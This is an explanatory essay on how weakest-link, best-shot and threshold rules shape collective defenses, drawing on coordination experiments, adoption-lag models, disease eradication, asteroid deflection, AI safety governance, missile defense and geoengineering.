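Larger raises worked no better than smaller ones. The bonus of 14 brought 7 of 24 failed firms to full effort, while the bonuses of 8 and 10 brought 8 of 14. These numbers are too small to show that larger raises do worse, but Brandts and Cooper reasonably conclude that a raise matters mainly as a signal for everyone to increase effort now. Some members increased their effort sharply at once, and where several did, the more cautious ones usually followed.

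A temporary raise can also have lasting effects. Brandts and Cooper gave ten firms a bonus of 14 for ten rounds and then cut it back to 6. Eight firms had a minimum above zero when the cut came. Four of them kept that minimum or returned to it after a dip, and in the other four it fell. Waiting too long to raise the bonus did some harm, as the members who moved up first gave up sooner when the others did not follow if their firm had spent twenty rounds at the low bonus instead of ten.

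Members of all these firms could see what each of the others had done. *Observability and Overcoming Coordination Failure in Organizations* (Brandts and Cooper, 2004) compared them with firms whose members learned only the lowest effort. Firms whose members saw every effort were better at escaping from failure, but no better at sustaining success after a bonus cut. When one member works harder and the others don't, the minimum doesn't change, so people who see only the minimum can't tell that anyone tried. Brandts and Cooper suggest that managers and policymakers should publicize even unsuccessful attempts.

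### Talking and growing

According to the earlier experiments that Weber reviews, talking helps small groups coordinate, but large groups still find it difficult, even though everyone in the game wants the same outcome. One likely reason is that when one member of a group of 16 makes a promise, each listener still has 14 others to worry about.

Weber's own remedy was to start with small groups. Two students played until they settled on a high number. Others then joined on a schedule that everyone knew, nearly always one at a time, until there were 12 players. The newcomers had seen the results of all earlier rounds in nine sessions, but not in three others. Five more groups started with all 12 players. The table compares the choices that all these groups made in their fourth round with 12 players.

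| How the group formed | Sessions | Lowest choice above 1 | Players choosing 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started with 12 | 5 | 1 session | 5% |
| Grew, newcomers knew the history | 9 | 5 sessions | 30% |
| Grew, newcomers did not know it | 3 | None | 0% |

In three of the nine sessions with informed newcomers, the minimum stayed at 7 as the group grew from two players to 12. No group that started large had managed this. In three others, the minimum had fallen to 1 by the time the group reached 12. With uninformed newcomers, it fell to 1 in every session by the time the group had eight members. Slow growth worked only when newcomers could see that the others had cooperated, and even then it often failed. The evidence is weaker than the number of students suggests, because players in the same session influence each other. If each session counts as one observation, a difference as large as that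 between the informed groups and those that started large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

People do not seem to realize how slowly a group has to grow. In another experiment, Weber let a participant act as manager and decide when to add members. All four managers added them too fast, and the minimum fell. Two started over at a slower pace and ended up with groups of 12 whose minimums were 6 and 7.

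More recent experiments give people some control over whom they play with. In *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017) let groups merge and members leave, in a game where larger groups could earn more. Large groups with efficient outcomes emerged in most of the communities. They grew from small groups that set a norm of full effort and did not panic when effort occasionally dipped. Initially doubtful players came to follow the norm.

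Excluding members who make no effort suits a company or a club, which can do without them, better than it suits a common defense. On Hirshleifer's island, the neighbors can refuse to deal with a landowner who won't build a dike, but the sea still comes in over his stretch of shore. Exclusion helps only if it also cuts the route by which he endangers the others, as when a network disconnects an unsafe computer.

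### From students to governments and companies

The effect of group size should carry over to governments and companies, because the reasoning behind it does not depend on the players being students or the sums being small. If all 193 member states of the United Nations faced the choice between 1 and 7 and decided independently, each would need to be 99.6% sure that each of the others would choose 7. Governments watch and follow each other, so the true requirement would be lower. But they also face more uncertainty than the students, who knew what everyone stood to gain.

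Most players in these experiments decide alone, whereas governments and companies decide through cabinets, boards and committees. That may help, since *Efficiency Gains from Team-Based Coordination* reports large-scale experimental evidence that coordination is more efficient when teams make the choices. AI agents have also been tested. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026), they play a ten-player weakest-link game with the same ratio of benefit to cost as the 1990 game, and in some versions they can discuss strategy first. The paper uses this and five other games to measure how cooperative the agents are, and the results predict how well teams of agents perform in scientific work.

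Other features of the laboratory make coordination look easier than it is. The students all had the same costs and wanted the same result, so their failures came from mistrust alone. The clinic from the earlier example would not go above its preferred effort even if it trusted the company completely. In a real group, unequal costs lower the level of protection, and mistrust can lower it further.

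The students could also go from 1 to 7 by writing down a different number. To make a similar change, a hospital has to buy equipment, train staff and perhaps shut down some systems for a while. This makes recovery slower, though it may make collapse slower too, because a hospital that has paid for better equipment has less reason to remove it when others fall behind.

Time is perhaps the biggest difference. Laboratory rounds take minutes, and even the successful remedies needed many of them. Brandts and Cooper measured their turnarounds over ten rounds, and Weber's groups took 17 or 18 rounds to grow from two members to 12. If each round stands for an annual budget, the turnaround would take ten years and the growth almost two decades.

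Finally, these experiments had no attacker. When the minimum was low, it cost every player money in that round, and the experimenter announced it straight away. A badly defended network may go unharmed for years, so its members get no such reminder. They may not know which of them is the weakest, though an attacker has good reason to find out.

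## From effort to dates: the last defender and the first attacker

Hirshleifer's rules combine amounts of effort and contain no dates. Extending his static theory to model when protection arrives requires an assumption he did not make, that every participant will eventually do enough and that they differ only in how long they take. The clinic that stopped at a 50% chance of success breaks this assumption. If a defense requires more effort than the clinic is willing to make, waiting longer will not produce it.

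With dates in place of efforts, the minimum and the maximum change places. If any one of n actors can supply a defense, everyone has it as soon as the fastest is ready. If all n must act, everyone waits for the slowest. Write t₁, t₂, …, tₙ for the participants' lags and T for the date on which the defense is in force:

- Best shot: T = min(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ), the shortest lag
- Weakest link: T = max(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ), the longest lag
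- Threshold of k participants: T = the k-th shortest lag

### The first, the last and those in between

The simplest assumption is that the lags are independent and exponential. With an exponential lag, a participant that hasn't finished has the same chance of finishing in the next month, however long it has already taken. If the average lag is m, the first of n participants is ready after m/n on average. With n − 1 participants left, the wait for the next one averages m/(n − 1), and so on until one is left and the wait averages m. The last participant is ready after the sum of these waits, which averages m(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n).

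The table applies this to an average lag of five years, for a group of ten and a group of 190, roughly the number of countries in the world.

| Participants needed | Group of 10 | Group of 190 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.5 years | 10 days |
| Half | 3.2 years | 3.5 years |
| 80% | 7.1 years | 8.0 years |
| 90% | 9.6 years | 11.4 years |
| All | 14.6 years | 29.1 years |

In the group of ten, the ninth participant is ready after 9.6 years and the tenth five years later, so the last participant accounts for a third of the whole wait. A threshold defense that can do without the slowest tenth saves those five years, and in the group of 190 it saves almost 18. The size of the group has little effect on the middle rows. The wait in the last row only doubles when the group becomes 19 times as large, because each extra participant adds less to the wait than the one before.

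The last row depends heavily on the assumption about lags, though. Exponential lags have a long tail, so a few participants take several times the average. If lags were spread evenly between zero and ten years, the average would still be five, but the last of ten participants would be ready after 9.1 years and the last of 190 after just under ten. A legal deadline that everyone obeys would cap lags in this way.

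Differences between participants have the opposite effect. Suppose nine of the ten have an average lag of two years and the tenth an average of 32, so the group's average is again five. The first participant is now ready in under three months, but the last takes more than 32 years. The average lag that adoption surveys tend to report is therefore a poor guide to either date.

### Lags that move together

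Real participants often wait for the same thing, such as a technical standard or a regulator's approval. Suppose half of the five-year average is a shared delay and the other half is each participant's own. The first of ten is then ready after 2.75 years instead of 0.5, and the last after 9.8 years instead of 14.6. If everyone acted on the same day, both rules would give the same date. This correlation helps weakest-link defenses and hurts best-shot ones, which benefit from many independent attempts.

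A shared pace can spread out the possible dates without changing the average. Suppose economic conditions are equally likely to make everyone quick, with an average lag of two years, or slow, with an average of eight. The last of ten still takes 14.6 years on average, but that is the midpoint between averages of 5.9 years in good conditions and 23.4 in bad ones, so someone planning for the average date would be wrong in nearly every case.

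### Why capable actors wait for each other

The half-year wait for the first of ten actors assumes that each works regardless of what the others do. Under best shot, each has a reason to wait instead, because it can free ride on the others' work.

*Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing* (Bliss and Nalebuff, 1984) models this as a waiting game. Everyone gains the same amount once somebody provides the good, but each participant has its own cost of providing it and does not know the others' costs. Each chooses how long to wait before providing the good itself. A participant with a low cost loses more by waiting, because its net gain is larger, and saves less if somebody else provides the good. So the participant with the lowest cost provides it, which is efficient, but only after a delay.

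Barbieri, Konrad and Malueg (2019), in *Preemption Contests Between Groups*, extend the game to several competing groups. With a single group, their equations reduce to those of Bliss and Nalebuff and give the average delay:

average delay = (1/ρ) × (n − 1)/n × average of [c/(V − c)]

Here V is each participant's benefit, c is the lowest cost in the group, and ρ is the discount rate, the rate at which a benefit loses value with delay. By waiting another month, a participant loses a month's worth of its net gain but avoids the whole cost if somebody else acts during that month. Participants hold out until the loss equals the expected saving.

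Suppose the defense is worth 10 to each actor, costs are spread evenly between 2 and 8, and the discount rate is 5% a year. The average delay is then 7.9 years with two actors, 8.0 with three and 6.3 with ten. A larger group is more likely to include someone with a low cost, but each member also waits longer, because more people might step in first. Barbieri and colleagues show that either effect can be the larger one. In this example, the average delay never falls below five years, however many actors there are, because even an actor with a cost near 2 expects that someone with a cost almost as low may act at any moment. *Multiple-Player War of Attrition with Asymmetric Private Values* (2023) identifies a special case in which the share of the benefit lost to delay is the same for any number of players.

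If there is also a 10% chance each year of an attack that would leave nothing worth protecting, the actors lose three times as much by waiting, so they act sooner. The ten actors then take 2.1 years on average, which is still four times the half-year in the simple model.

The result depends on participants not knowing each other's costs. Bilodeau and Slivinski (1994), in *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing*, assume that everyone knows everyone's costs and benefits, and that the benefits last only for a limited time. Each participant then has a date after which the job is no longer worth doing. The participant with the latest date would do the job once everyone else's date had passed, because no one else would do it then. The others know this and would wait. Reasoning backward from the end, the participant with the latest date sees that it gains nothing by waiting, so it acts immediately.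 The volunteer is the one with the highest ratio of benefit to cost, the most impatience or the longest time to enjoy the result.

So if it is obvious who should supply a best-shot defense, the theory gives little reason to expect a delay. The risk of delay is greatest when several actors are about equally capable and can plausibly claim that the job would be hard for them. Rivalry between groups can also make actors move sooner. In the game that Barbieri and colleagues study, the first actor wins a prize for its own group and leaves the other groups with nothing, and every participant acts sooner when there are more groups. A defense that benefits rivals equally does not create this incentive.

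Laboratory evidence supports the basic prediction. *The volunteer's dilemma explains the bystander effect* reports an experiment with a timed version of the game, in which people helped immediately when alone but later and less often in groups.

### The race against the first attacker

Whether a defense arrives in time depends on when the first attack comes. Attackers follow a best-shot rule, because only one of them has to succeed. If 20 hostile groups worked independently and each needed 200 years on average to mount an attack, the first attack would come after ten years on average. Doubling the number of groups would halve that time.

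Let a be the average time until the first attack, again with an exponential distribution, and start both clocks on the same day. While k defenders are still unready, the chance that one of them finishes before the attack comes is ka/(ka + m). A best-shot defense has to win only the first of these races, with all n defenders still at work:

chance of being in time = na/(na + m)

A weakest-link defense has to win all of them in a row, so its chance is the product:

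[na/(na + m)] × [(n − 1)a/((n − 1)a + m)] × … × [a/(a + m)]

For ten defenders with an average lag of five years and a first attack expected in ten, the chance that at least one defender is ready in time (best-shot) is 100/105, or about 95%. The chance that all ten are ready (weakest-link) is 100/105 × 90/95 × … × 10/15, or about 27%, even though the average lag is half the expected time to the first attack. For a threshold defense, the chance is the product of the first factors in this series, one for each required adopter.

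The next table adds the average exposure window, counted as zero whenever the defense comes first.

| Defense needs | In force before the first attack | Average exposure window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 95% | 9 days |
| 8 of 10 | 51% | 2.2 years |
| 9 of 10 | 41% | 3.7 years |
| All 10 | 27% | 7.3 years |
| 152 of 190 (80%) | 45% | 2.5 years |
| All 190 | 6% | 19.8 years |

As attackers speed up, the best-shot defense's chance of arriving in time falls gradually, while the weakest-link defense's chance soon falls close to zero. If the first attack is expected in five years instead of ten, the best-shot defense still has a 91% chance and the weakest-link defense has 9%. If the attack is expected in one year, the chances are 67% and about one in three thousand.

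Correlated lags bring the weakest-link and best-shot chances closer together. The shared delay described above raises the weakest-link chance from 27% to 40% and lowers the best-shot chance from 95% to 78%. The shared pace raises the weakest-link chance to 36%, because the group is sometimes quick enough to finish well before the attack, and hardly affects the best-shot chance. The waiting game also lowers the best-shot chance. In the example with a 10% yearly chance of attack, the defense arrives first 84% of the time, and including the time to build it would reduce that further.

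### Attackers who choose their target

The weakest-link formula assumes that the first attacker will find any defender who is not ready. An attacker who struck one of the ten defenders at random would find that defender ready 67% of the time. The difference between that and the formula's 27% is the attacker's gain from knowing which defenders are not ready, or from being able to try each one until an attack succeeds.

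Economists have studied this advantage as a contest over several fronts. In *Asymmetric Conflict*, Clark and Konrad (2007) model a defender who must hold every front and an attacker who needs to win only one. If there are many fronts, the defender's payoff is zero, even if each front is easier to defend than to attack. In equilibrium, defenders sometimes surrender without making any effort, because defending one front may not be worth the effort when another will probably fall.

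Luck plays a large part in Clark and Konrad's model, where the attacker attacks all the fronts and each side's chance of winning a front equals its share of the total spending there. Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, remove this luck. Both sides commit their forces at the same time, and the side that commits more force to a target wins it for certain. Under these rules, the attacker strikes at most one target, chosen at random, so the defender still has to account for all of them.

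Kovenock and Roberson show that a defender who must hold all n targets gains only if it values success more than n times as much as the attacker does. Suppose success is worth 100 to the defender and 20 to the attacker. With three targets, the defender's expected net payoff is 100 − 3 × 20 = 40, and the attacker launches no attack 40% of the time. With five targets, the defender's expected net payoff is zero. With ten, the defender leaves every target unguarded half the time in the equilibrium they construct.

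Redundancy reverses the result. If the ten targets are copies and the defender needs only one to survive, the attacker has to win all ten, and the defender can expect to keep 100 − 20/10 = 98. With the same forces and targets, the defender can expect to keep almost everything or nothing, depending on the aggregation rule.

Laboratory attackers concentrate their forces even when the theory predicts that they will spread them. In a later version of the paper, Kovenock and Roberson (2017) describe an experiment with a single weakest-link network. When the higher force always won, attackers struck one random target more than 80% of the time, as predicted. When luck played a part, the theory predicted attacks on every target, but attackers did this less than 30% of the time and struck only one target almost 45% of the time.

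These models have a single defender who controls every target, which leaves out the problem of getting separate defenders to act. *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2016) puts a group on each side. The attackers follow a best-shot rule and the defenders a weakest-link rule, and each side's chance of winning is its share of the combined effort. In every equilibrium, one attacker makes an effort while the others free ride, and all the defenders make the same effort. If the prize is worth 8 to everyone, the defenders can reach an effort of 2 each against an attacker whose effort is also 2, which gives them a 50% chance of winning. But they can also get stuck at a lower effort, as in the minimum-effort game. At 0.5 each, the attacker's effort is 1.5 and the defenders' chance falls to 25%.

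Attackers may also free ride, each waiting for another to act, which would give defenders time. This is plausible for groups with a common political aim, since each would be content for another to carry out the attack. Thieves who keep what they steal have no reason to wait, and the fear that someone else will steal the same thing first should make them hurry.

An attacker who can choose among targets also makes the defenders compete. Lee (2013), in *Defending Multiple Terrorist Targets*, models a terrorist who attacks the most vulnerable of several identical targets. Each target can shift the attack onto the others by being slightly better protected than the weakest of them, so effort above the minimum helps that target and harms the rest. Since all of them try to shift the attack, none succeeds for long, and together they spend too much on deterrence. Under the ordinary weakest-link rule,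 by contrast, effort above the minimum is useless and participants do too little.

The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of harm. In Lee's model, only the target that is hit suffers, while everyone on Hirshleifer's island drowns. Lee proposes a binding contract in which the targets share the victim's losses, so that none of them gains by diverting an attack to another. The contract works best if outsiders can establish who the intended victim was even when an attack fails, which Lee expects to be harder between governments than between private companies.

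Diversion also affects when a defense starts to reduce total harm. Suppose attackers carry out one attack a year and can always find an operator without the defense. With ten unprotected operators, each has a 10% chance of being the year's victim. When nine have adopted the defense, the tenth is hit every year. Adoption only shifts the harm between operators until the last one is protected or attackers give up because finding a victim is too much trouble. Late adopters therefore face a growing risk, which should make them hurry if they know about it.

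### When the slowest endangers only itself

The minimum rule overstates the danger when each operator protects only itself, like the hospitals on separate systems, and adopting the defense does not divert attacks to others. With an average lag of five years, about six of ten operators have the defense after five years, and between eight and nine have it after ten. Under the minimum rule, all ten count as unprotected until the last one has it, which takes 14.6 years on average.

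The right measure in such a case is the number of unprotected operators added up over time, which comes to 50 operator-years for ten operators. If one very slow operator takes an extra 20 years, the total rises to 70, which is bad for its customers but doesn't undo the other operators' protection. Under a true weakest-link rule, everybody would stay unprotected for those extra 20 years.

Where participants can buy separate protection, as in Brooks's objection to the island example, a careful participant likewise has to wait only until its own protection is ready. The minimum rule also counts any gap as a complete failure. If operators can notice a breach quickly and reverse the damage, a gap that lasts a few more years may do little harm, but a released pathogen or a stolen secret is harder to take back.

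### Smallpox and polio

We can compare the model with real dates for disease eradication, one of Barrett's examples of a weakest-link good. Edward Jenner tested his smallpox vaccine in 1796. The World Health Organization (WHO) started its intensified eradication program in 1967 and declared the disease eradicated in 1980. One doctor in one country invented the vaccine, but the last adopter came 184 years later.

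A country that vaccinated its own people was largely safe in the meantime, whatever its neighbors did, but it could not stop vaccinating until the slowest country had finished. The minimum rule therefore overstates how long people remained in danger but correctly describes how long they had to keep paying for vaccination. Barrett similarly argues, in a chapter on polio for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Expert Paper Series Seven* (2006), that the economics of eradication depend entirely on whether vaccination can eventually stop.

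Independent lags cannot explain the dates. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 of 190 countries still had smallpox in 1967. If the lags were exponential, the average lag would have to be about 93 years to leave that many countries after 171 years. The remaining 30 would then need about 370 more years, but they took 13. Better vaccines, transport and health services must explain part of the difference, but the campaign must too, because it did not leave each country to finish in its own time.

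A campaign moves help to whoever is still behind, so participants no longer finish independently. In the group of ten, the wait for the next participant starts at half a year and grows to five years as fewer remain at work. If every team that finished then helped those that had not, and was as useful there as at home, each wait would stay at half a year and the last participant would be ready after five years instead of 14.6. The chance of beating an attack expected in ten years would rise from 27% to 61%. The last of 190 participants would also be ready after five years, so the size of the group would no longer matter.

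Help is rarely so easy to deliver, because a campaign that has enough vaccine still needs someone to let its vaccinators in. The task force suggests that smallpox eradication may have been possible only because of a break in Sudan's long civil war, which the WHO had neither the means nor the authority to stop.

Polio shows what happens when that last step keeps failing. The first vaccine dates from 1955 and the global eradication campaign from 1988. In Pakistan, cases fell from an estimated 20,000 in the early 1990s to 31 in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Pakistan confirms 5th polio case of 2026* (2026). Yet Pakistan and Afghanistan still have endemic wild poliovirus, 38 years after the campaign began. This is less surprising under the simple model, in which the last two of 190 independent participants account for about a quarter of the total wait.

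Cases have not fallen steadily in the final stretch either. WHO figures in *Polio Global update* (2026) show 176 cases of wild polio worldwide in 2019, 6 in 2021, 99 in 2024 and 52 in 2025. Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026) reports that Afghanistan alone had 42 cases in 2026 by late October, twice its total for all of 2025. Pakistan confirmed its tenth of the year in November. The two countries have therefore had at least 52 cases, so 2026 has already matched 2025 with a month to go. Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 10th polio case of 2026* (2026) adds that Pakistan planned to vaccinate more than 45 million children in a week-long campaign starting on December 12.

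Correlation hurts here because a setback in one of the two remaining countries becomes a setback in the other, so neither can safely finish alone. Afghan health authorities blame the rise in cases on the mass return of refugees from Pakistan, where the virus still circulates. Other countries are also at risk. The WHO figures include eight cases in Mozambique in 2022, and samples from Germany contained the wild virus in October 2025, although Germany had no cases.

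Polio also breaks an unstated assumption of the formulas, that a participant who has finished stays finished. Every year's newborns have to be vaccinated, and a country that neglects this becomes a weak link again. Where too few children are immune, the weakened virus in the oral vaccine can spread from child to child and regain its ability to cause paralysis. Health Policy Watch's *Wild poliovirus transmission persists in Afghanistan and Pakistan* gives a WHO count of 151 cases of the main vaccine-derived type across 13 countries. GPEI's *Polio This Week* (2026), the eradication campaign's weekly bulletin, listed new vaccine-derived cases in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and South Sudan in early October 2026. Neither country has endemic wild polio, but both still have to vaccinate enough children every year to keep vaccine-derived strains from spreading.

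## Defenses that one capable actor can supply

Asteroid deflection is a best-shot defense. One space agency can develop the method and carry it out, and once the asteroid misses, every country is safe, even if the others did nothing. Few defenses are like this, because most inventions protect people only after somebody has installed them.

### Who would pay to move an asteroid?

In his commentary for Resources, Barrett imagines that an asteroid will hit Earth in 25 years and almost certainly wipe out humanity. He is confident that somebody would pay to deflect it. A single country would gain enough to do the whole job without international cooperation, so the only real limit would be technical. In terms of the earlier model, the benefit so far exceeds the cost that the effort one country prefers is close to the best effort for everyone.

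Anomaly is less optimistic, because leaders would still rather have another capable country pay. So far, though, the countries with the most to lose have paid. The Richmond Fed names the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union as the most active funders of work to track and defend against asteroids. The sums are small for a large economy. The Planetary Society's *Cost of the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) mission* puts the cost of NASA's 2022 test of the method at $324.5 million, or about a dollar for each American.

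In that test, a 580 kg spacecraft hit Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 meters wide that orbits a larger one called Didymos, at 6.1 km per second. Neither asteroid posed a threat to Earth. The collision shortened Dimorphos's 12-hour orbit by 33 minutes. According to NASA, the debris thrown off by the impact roughly doubled the push from the spacecraft alone. The pair's 770-day orbit around the Sun also changed by 0.15 seconds.

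That change is tiny, but it adds up with every orbit. Dimorphos also makes up less than 1% of the pair's mass, so the same push would have a larger effect on an asteroid of its size traveling alone. By a rough calculation, it would shift that asteroid's timing by more than three minutes over 25 years, about as long as Earth takes to travel a distance equal to its own radius. That might be just enough to turn a direct hit into a miss, but with five years' notice the push would fall well short. A best-shot defense can therefore still arrive too late, and much of the work is finding asteroids early. Congress provided $300 million in fiscal 2026 for NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will search for them, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*.

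One successful test does not show that the method is reliable. Astronomy Now's *NASA’s spacecraft impact left stadium-sized crater in asteroid, ESA’s Hera reveals* (2026) reports that when a European spacecraft reached the pair this autumn, it found that the crater is almost as wide as Dimorphos, the asteroid is tumbling, and hundreds of boulders are moving around the two bodies. The deflection was also larger than models had predicted, and the extra deflection is useful only if engineers can learn to predict it.

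More countries may become able to deflect asteroids. *China eyes first kinetic impact test for asteroid defense* (Sun, 2026) reports that China is studying a test on an asteroid only about 30 meters wide. A second capable country would be a useful backup, but the first might then delay in the hope that the second will act.

### When the asteroid threatens only some countries

Barrett's argument works for an asteroid that would kill everyone. An asteroid at least 1 km wide could cause destruction on a global scale, but most surveys predict no impact of that size in the next century (Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin, 2026, *Enabling planetary defense*). Astronomers know much less about asteroids under 200 meters wide, which could devastate a region. A country with rockets may gain little from stopping one headed for another country.

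Astronomers discovered asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024 and at first gave it a 1.3% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. It could have landed in India, among other places. Later observations ruled out the danger. Two groups endorsed by the United Nations responded to the initial warning, but Kendal and her colleagues describe the result as a plan to make a plan, with no clear answer about who would act. One of the groups, the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), has noted that no nation seems willing to take responsibility for planetary defense.

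The law does little to encourage a state to rescue others from an asteroid. A summary by SMPAG's legal working group (SMPAG, 2021) concludes that a state has no duty under international law to help other states in any particular way. But a state that tries to help takes on a liability that it would avoid by doing nothing. If the asteroid lands in a different country, the state would ordinarily have to compensate that country, even if it took every reasonable care.

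Nuclear explosives are widely considered the only option available today for an asteroid that is discovered at short notice or is more than 2 km wide. But SMPAG's lawyers read the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 as prohibiting this use, though a state might plead necessity if there were no other way to prevent a catastrophe. Kendal and colleagues see some room for a narrower reading, since the treaty's purpose was to protect the human environment from radioactivity.

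They want an agreement that settles such questions in advance. This fits Barrett's own table of public goods, which AI Impacts (2016) reproduces. For single best efforts, the table lists cooperation as often necessary to decide what should be done and who should pay, but enforcement as normally no great challenge. A country doesn't need a treaty to make it save itself, but a treaty becomes useful when the country has to save others or when saving itself might endanger them.

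### AI-era candidates

AI Impacts also applied Barrett's table to AI and classed the technical problem of making a superintelligent system safe as a single best effort. As with deflecting an asteroid, some government would probably make a serious attempt to solve it, at least if governments were not racing each other.

Finding a method of aligning AI systems (making them pursue the goals their developers intend) is a best-shot problem, because one laboratory could find it and publish it the same day. But the method does nothing for a system whose developer doesn't use it. If one unsafe system could harm everyone, protection is weakest link and arrives only when the most careless developer adopts the method. Alignment fits the best-shot category better under an assumption that AI Impacts discusses, that the first superintelligent system might have unprecedented power to shape the world. If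 that system could keep later ones in check, only its developer would need the method. Protection would then depend on whichever developer finishes first, who may not be the most careful.

Verification methods, which check whether a system is safe, have the same limitation. A test helps against a dangerous model only if somebody runs it on that model and somebody acts on the result.

Repairing a flaw in software that a provider runs on its own servers is closer to the asteroid case. Suppose a company provides email to a million organizations and discovers that intruders can read their messages. It repairs its servers overnight, which protects all its customers, including those that have never heard of the flaw. The adoption lag is only the time the provider takes to repair its servers. If the organizations ran the software on their own machines, each would have to install the repair itself.

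The same holds for an AI model that people can use only through its developer's servers. The developer can add a safeguard for every user at once or withdraw the model, but it cannot do either for copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Control over a hosted model protects the public only if there is no easy substitute. If one provider refuses to help with a cyberattack, the attacker can try another, so protection across providers may be weakest-link even though each provider can protect its own service alone.

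Early warning of a new pathogen needs several contributors, but far from all. Suppose a monitoring site at a major airport has a 20% chance of detecting a new virus in a given week, and that sites detect it independently. Five sites give a 67% chance of a warning that week, and eight give 83%. A ninth adds only about 3 percentage points. If health authorities need at least an 80% chance, eight sites can supply this threshold defense for the whole world, whatever other countries do.

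These sites would catch the virus only after it had started to travel. Stopping an outbreak where it begins requires monitoring everywhere one could start, which is much closer to a weakest-link problem. People also still have to respond to the warning.

### Testing the Oxford classification

The most detailed attempt to sort AI safety work by these rules is a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, use three classes and give examples of each:

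- Aggregate effort (total effort): countries develop standards for safety assessment together, much as they had to act together to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.
- Weakest link: every jurisdiction where people develop or deploy AI has basic safety capabilities and monitoring, because unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone.
- Single best shot: researchers make fundamental advances in formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification) or in robustness (reliable behavior under unusual or hostile conditions).

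The answers to the two-question test often change between the making of a defense and its use, so the table separates the two.

| Example | Does everyone lose if one stops? | Does everyone gain if only one improves? | Likely rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a safety standard | Only if it is the main author | Only if its draft is or becomes the best | Best shot or better shot |
| Applying the standard | Yes, if developers can move there | Mainly if it is the most lax | Weakest link or weaker link |
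| Monitoring in every jurisdiction | Yes, if the harm crosses borders | Only if it is the weakest | Weakest link |
| Discovering a verification method | Only if it is the main provider | Only if it overtakes or already is the best | Best shot |
| Using the verification method | Yes, if one unsafe system can harm all | Only if it is the weakest | Weakest link |

Safety standards, the example given for aggregate effort, fit their class worst. Emissions of ozone-destroying chemicals add up, so a ton cut in any country helps by roughly the same amount, but ten mediocre safety standards are not worth one good one. Blomquist and colleagues also warn that developers may move to places with less burdensome rules, which suggests that safety depends on the laxest jurisdiction rather than on the sum of everyone's efforts.

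The weakest-link example holds for systems whose failures cross borders, but less well for deployment in general. If one country lets employers use a biased hiring program, the program harms applicants in that country but not elsewhere.

The best-shot example is right about discovery, but Blomquist and colleagues say that solutions would also have to reach everyone. They offer the three classes as parts of a combined strategy, so a mixed result does little to weaken their argument. The practical danger is that a government could fund only the best-shot part, see the breakthrough announced, and assume the protection is in place.

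### Suppliers who keep a defense to themselves

A country that deflects an asteroid cannot avoid protecting its neighbors too, but suppliers of most AI-era defenses can exclude others. Economists call a benefit that is nonrival but excludable a club good, and a safety method can be one as long as its inventor keeps it secret.

Blomquist and colleagues suggest that governments might withhold safety research because some of it also makes AI systems more capable, so sharing it could strengthen a rival. Better tools for understanding what happens inside a model, for example, could improve oversight but also help developers build more powerful and riskier systems. Companies also have a commercial motive to withhold safety research, because they have less reason to pay for it if others expect them to give it away.

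The tension affects some kinds of safety work more than others. Blomquist and colleagues list testing protocols, tools that detect harmful content and procedures for responding to incidents as fairly easy to separate from capabilities. Alignment research is harder to separate. For such cases, they suggest disclosing selectively through trusted intermediaries or having countries with advanced AI but no stake in the rivalry take the lead. Few countries currently fit that second description, since those with the most advanced systems are also the main rivals.

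### Missile shields

A missile shield that protects only one country can make others less safe than if there were no shield. Nuclear powers deter each other because each could retaliate after an attack. If one builds a good enough shield, its rivals can no longer count on retaliation. They may build more missiles, or be tempted to strike early in a crisis.

Deaile explains in *Missile Defense Reimagined* that the United States has kept its number of interceptors small, and made that public, to avoid threatening Russia's and China's ability to retaliate. Golden Dome, which began with an executive order in January 2025, aims at much wider protection of the American homeland. Deaile thinks it could offer limited protection against smaller nuclear states and reassure allies, but might unsettle relations with Russia and China unless the United States deploys it with restraint.

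Golden Dome is modeled on Israel's missile defense, which intercepted nearly 99% of the roughly 320 drones and missiles that Iran launched in April 2024. The rate reportedly fell to 90% or lower against later attacks with more advanced weapons. In an attack of the same size, about 32 weapons would get through at a 90% rate, compared with about 3 at 99%. Even 3 would be a disaster if they carried nuclear warheads. Golden Dome would also have to cover the continental United States, which is about 300 times as large as Israel.

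McGuire (2004), in *Economics of Strategic Defense and the Global Public Good*, sets four tests for a strategic defense. It must be technically feasible, politically feasible, and expensive for an adversary to overwhelm, and it must preserve the stability of mutual deterrence. Past proposals failed all four, but he argues that a defense might become viable if supplied as a global public good.

A shield over every country is attractive because it would not leave its owner free to attack the others. But a rival would have to trust the operator not to switch off the rival's protection during a war. Joint control might provide that trust, though it would require the owner to give adversaries a say over its most sensitive defenses. Supplying the shield globally therefore helps with the second test but makes the fourth harder to pass.

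### When one actor goes too far

The best-shot rule assumes that more protection is never worse. This assumption fails for cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, which Barrett's table lists as geoengineering under single best efforts. Spraying may be cheap enough for one country to do alone, and countries disagree about how much cooling they want.

The economist Martin Weitzman called this a "free-driver" problem in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (2015). The country that wants the most of a good sets the level for everybody, so the result can be too much of it, whereas free riding leads to too little.

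Suppose five countries prefer cooling of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.5°C. For each country, every tenth of a degree too little does 1 unit of harm, and every tenth too much does 3. If the last country acts alone and cools the planet by 1.5°C, it gets the cooling it prefers, but the other four suffer 135 units of harm in total. With no cooling, the five countries would suffer only 30. Total harm is lowest at 0.2°C of cooling, where it is 28.

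Weitzman proposes a supermajority vote. When too much does three times as much harm as too little, an increase should need the support of three quarters of the countries. In the example, four out of five countries would vote to go from 0 to 0.2°C, but only three would vote to go further, so the increase stops at 0.2°C, which is the best level.

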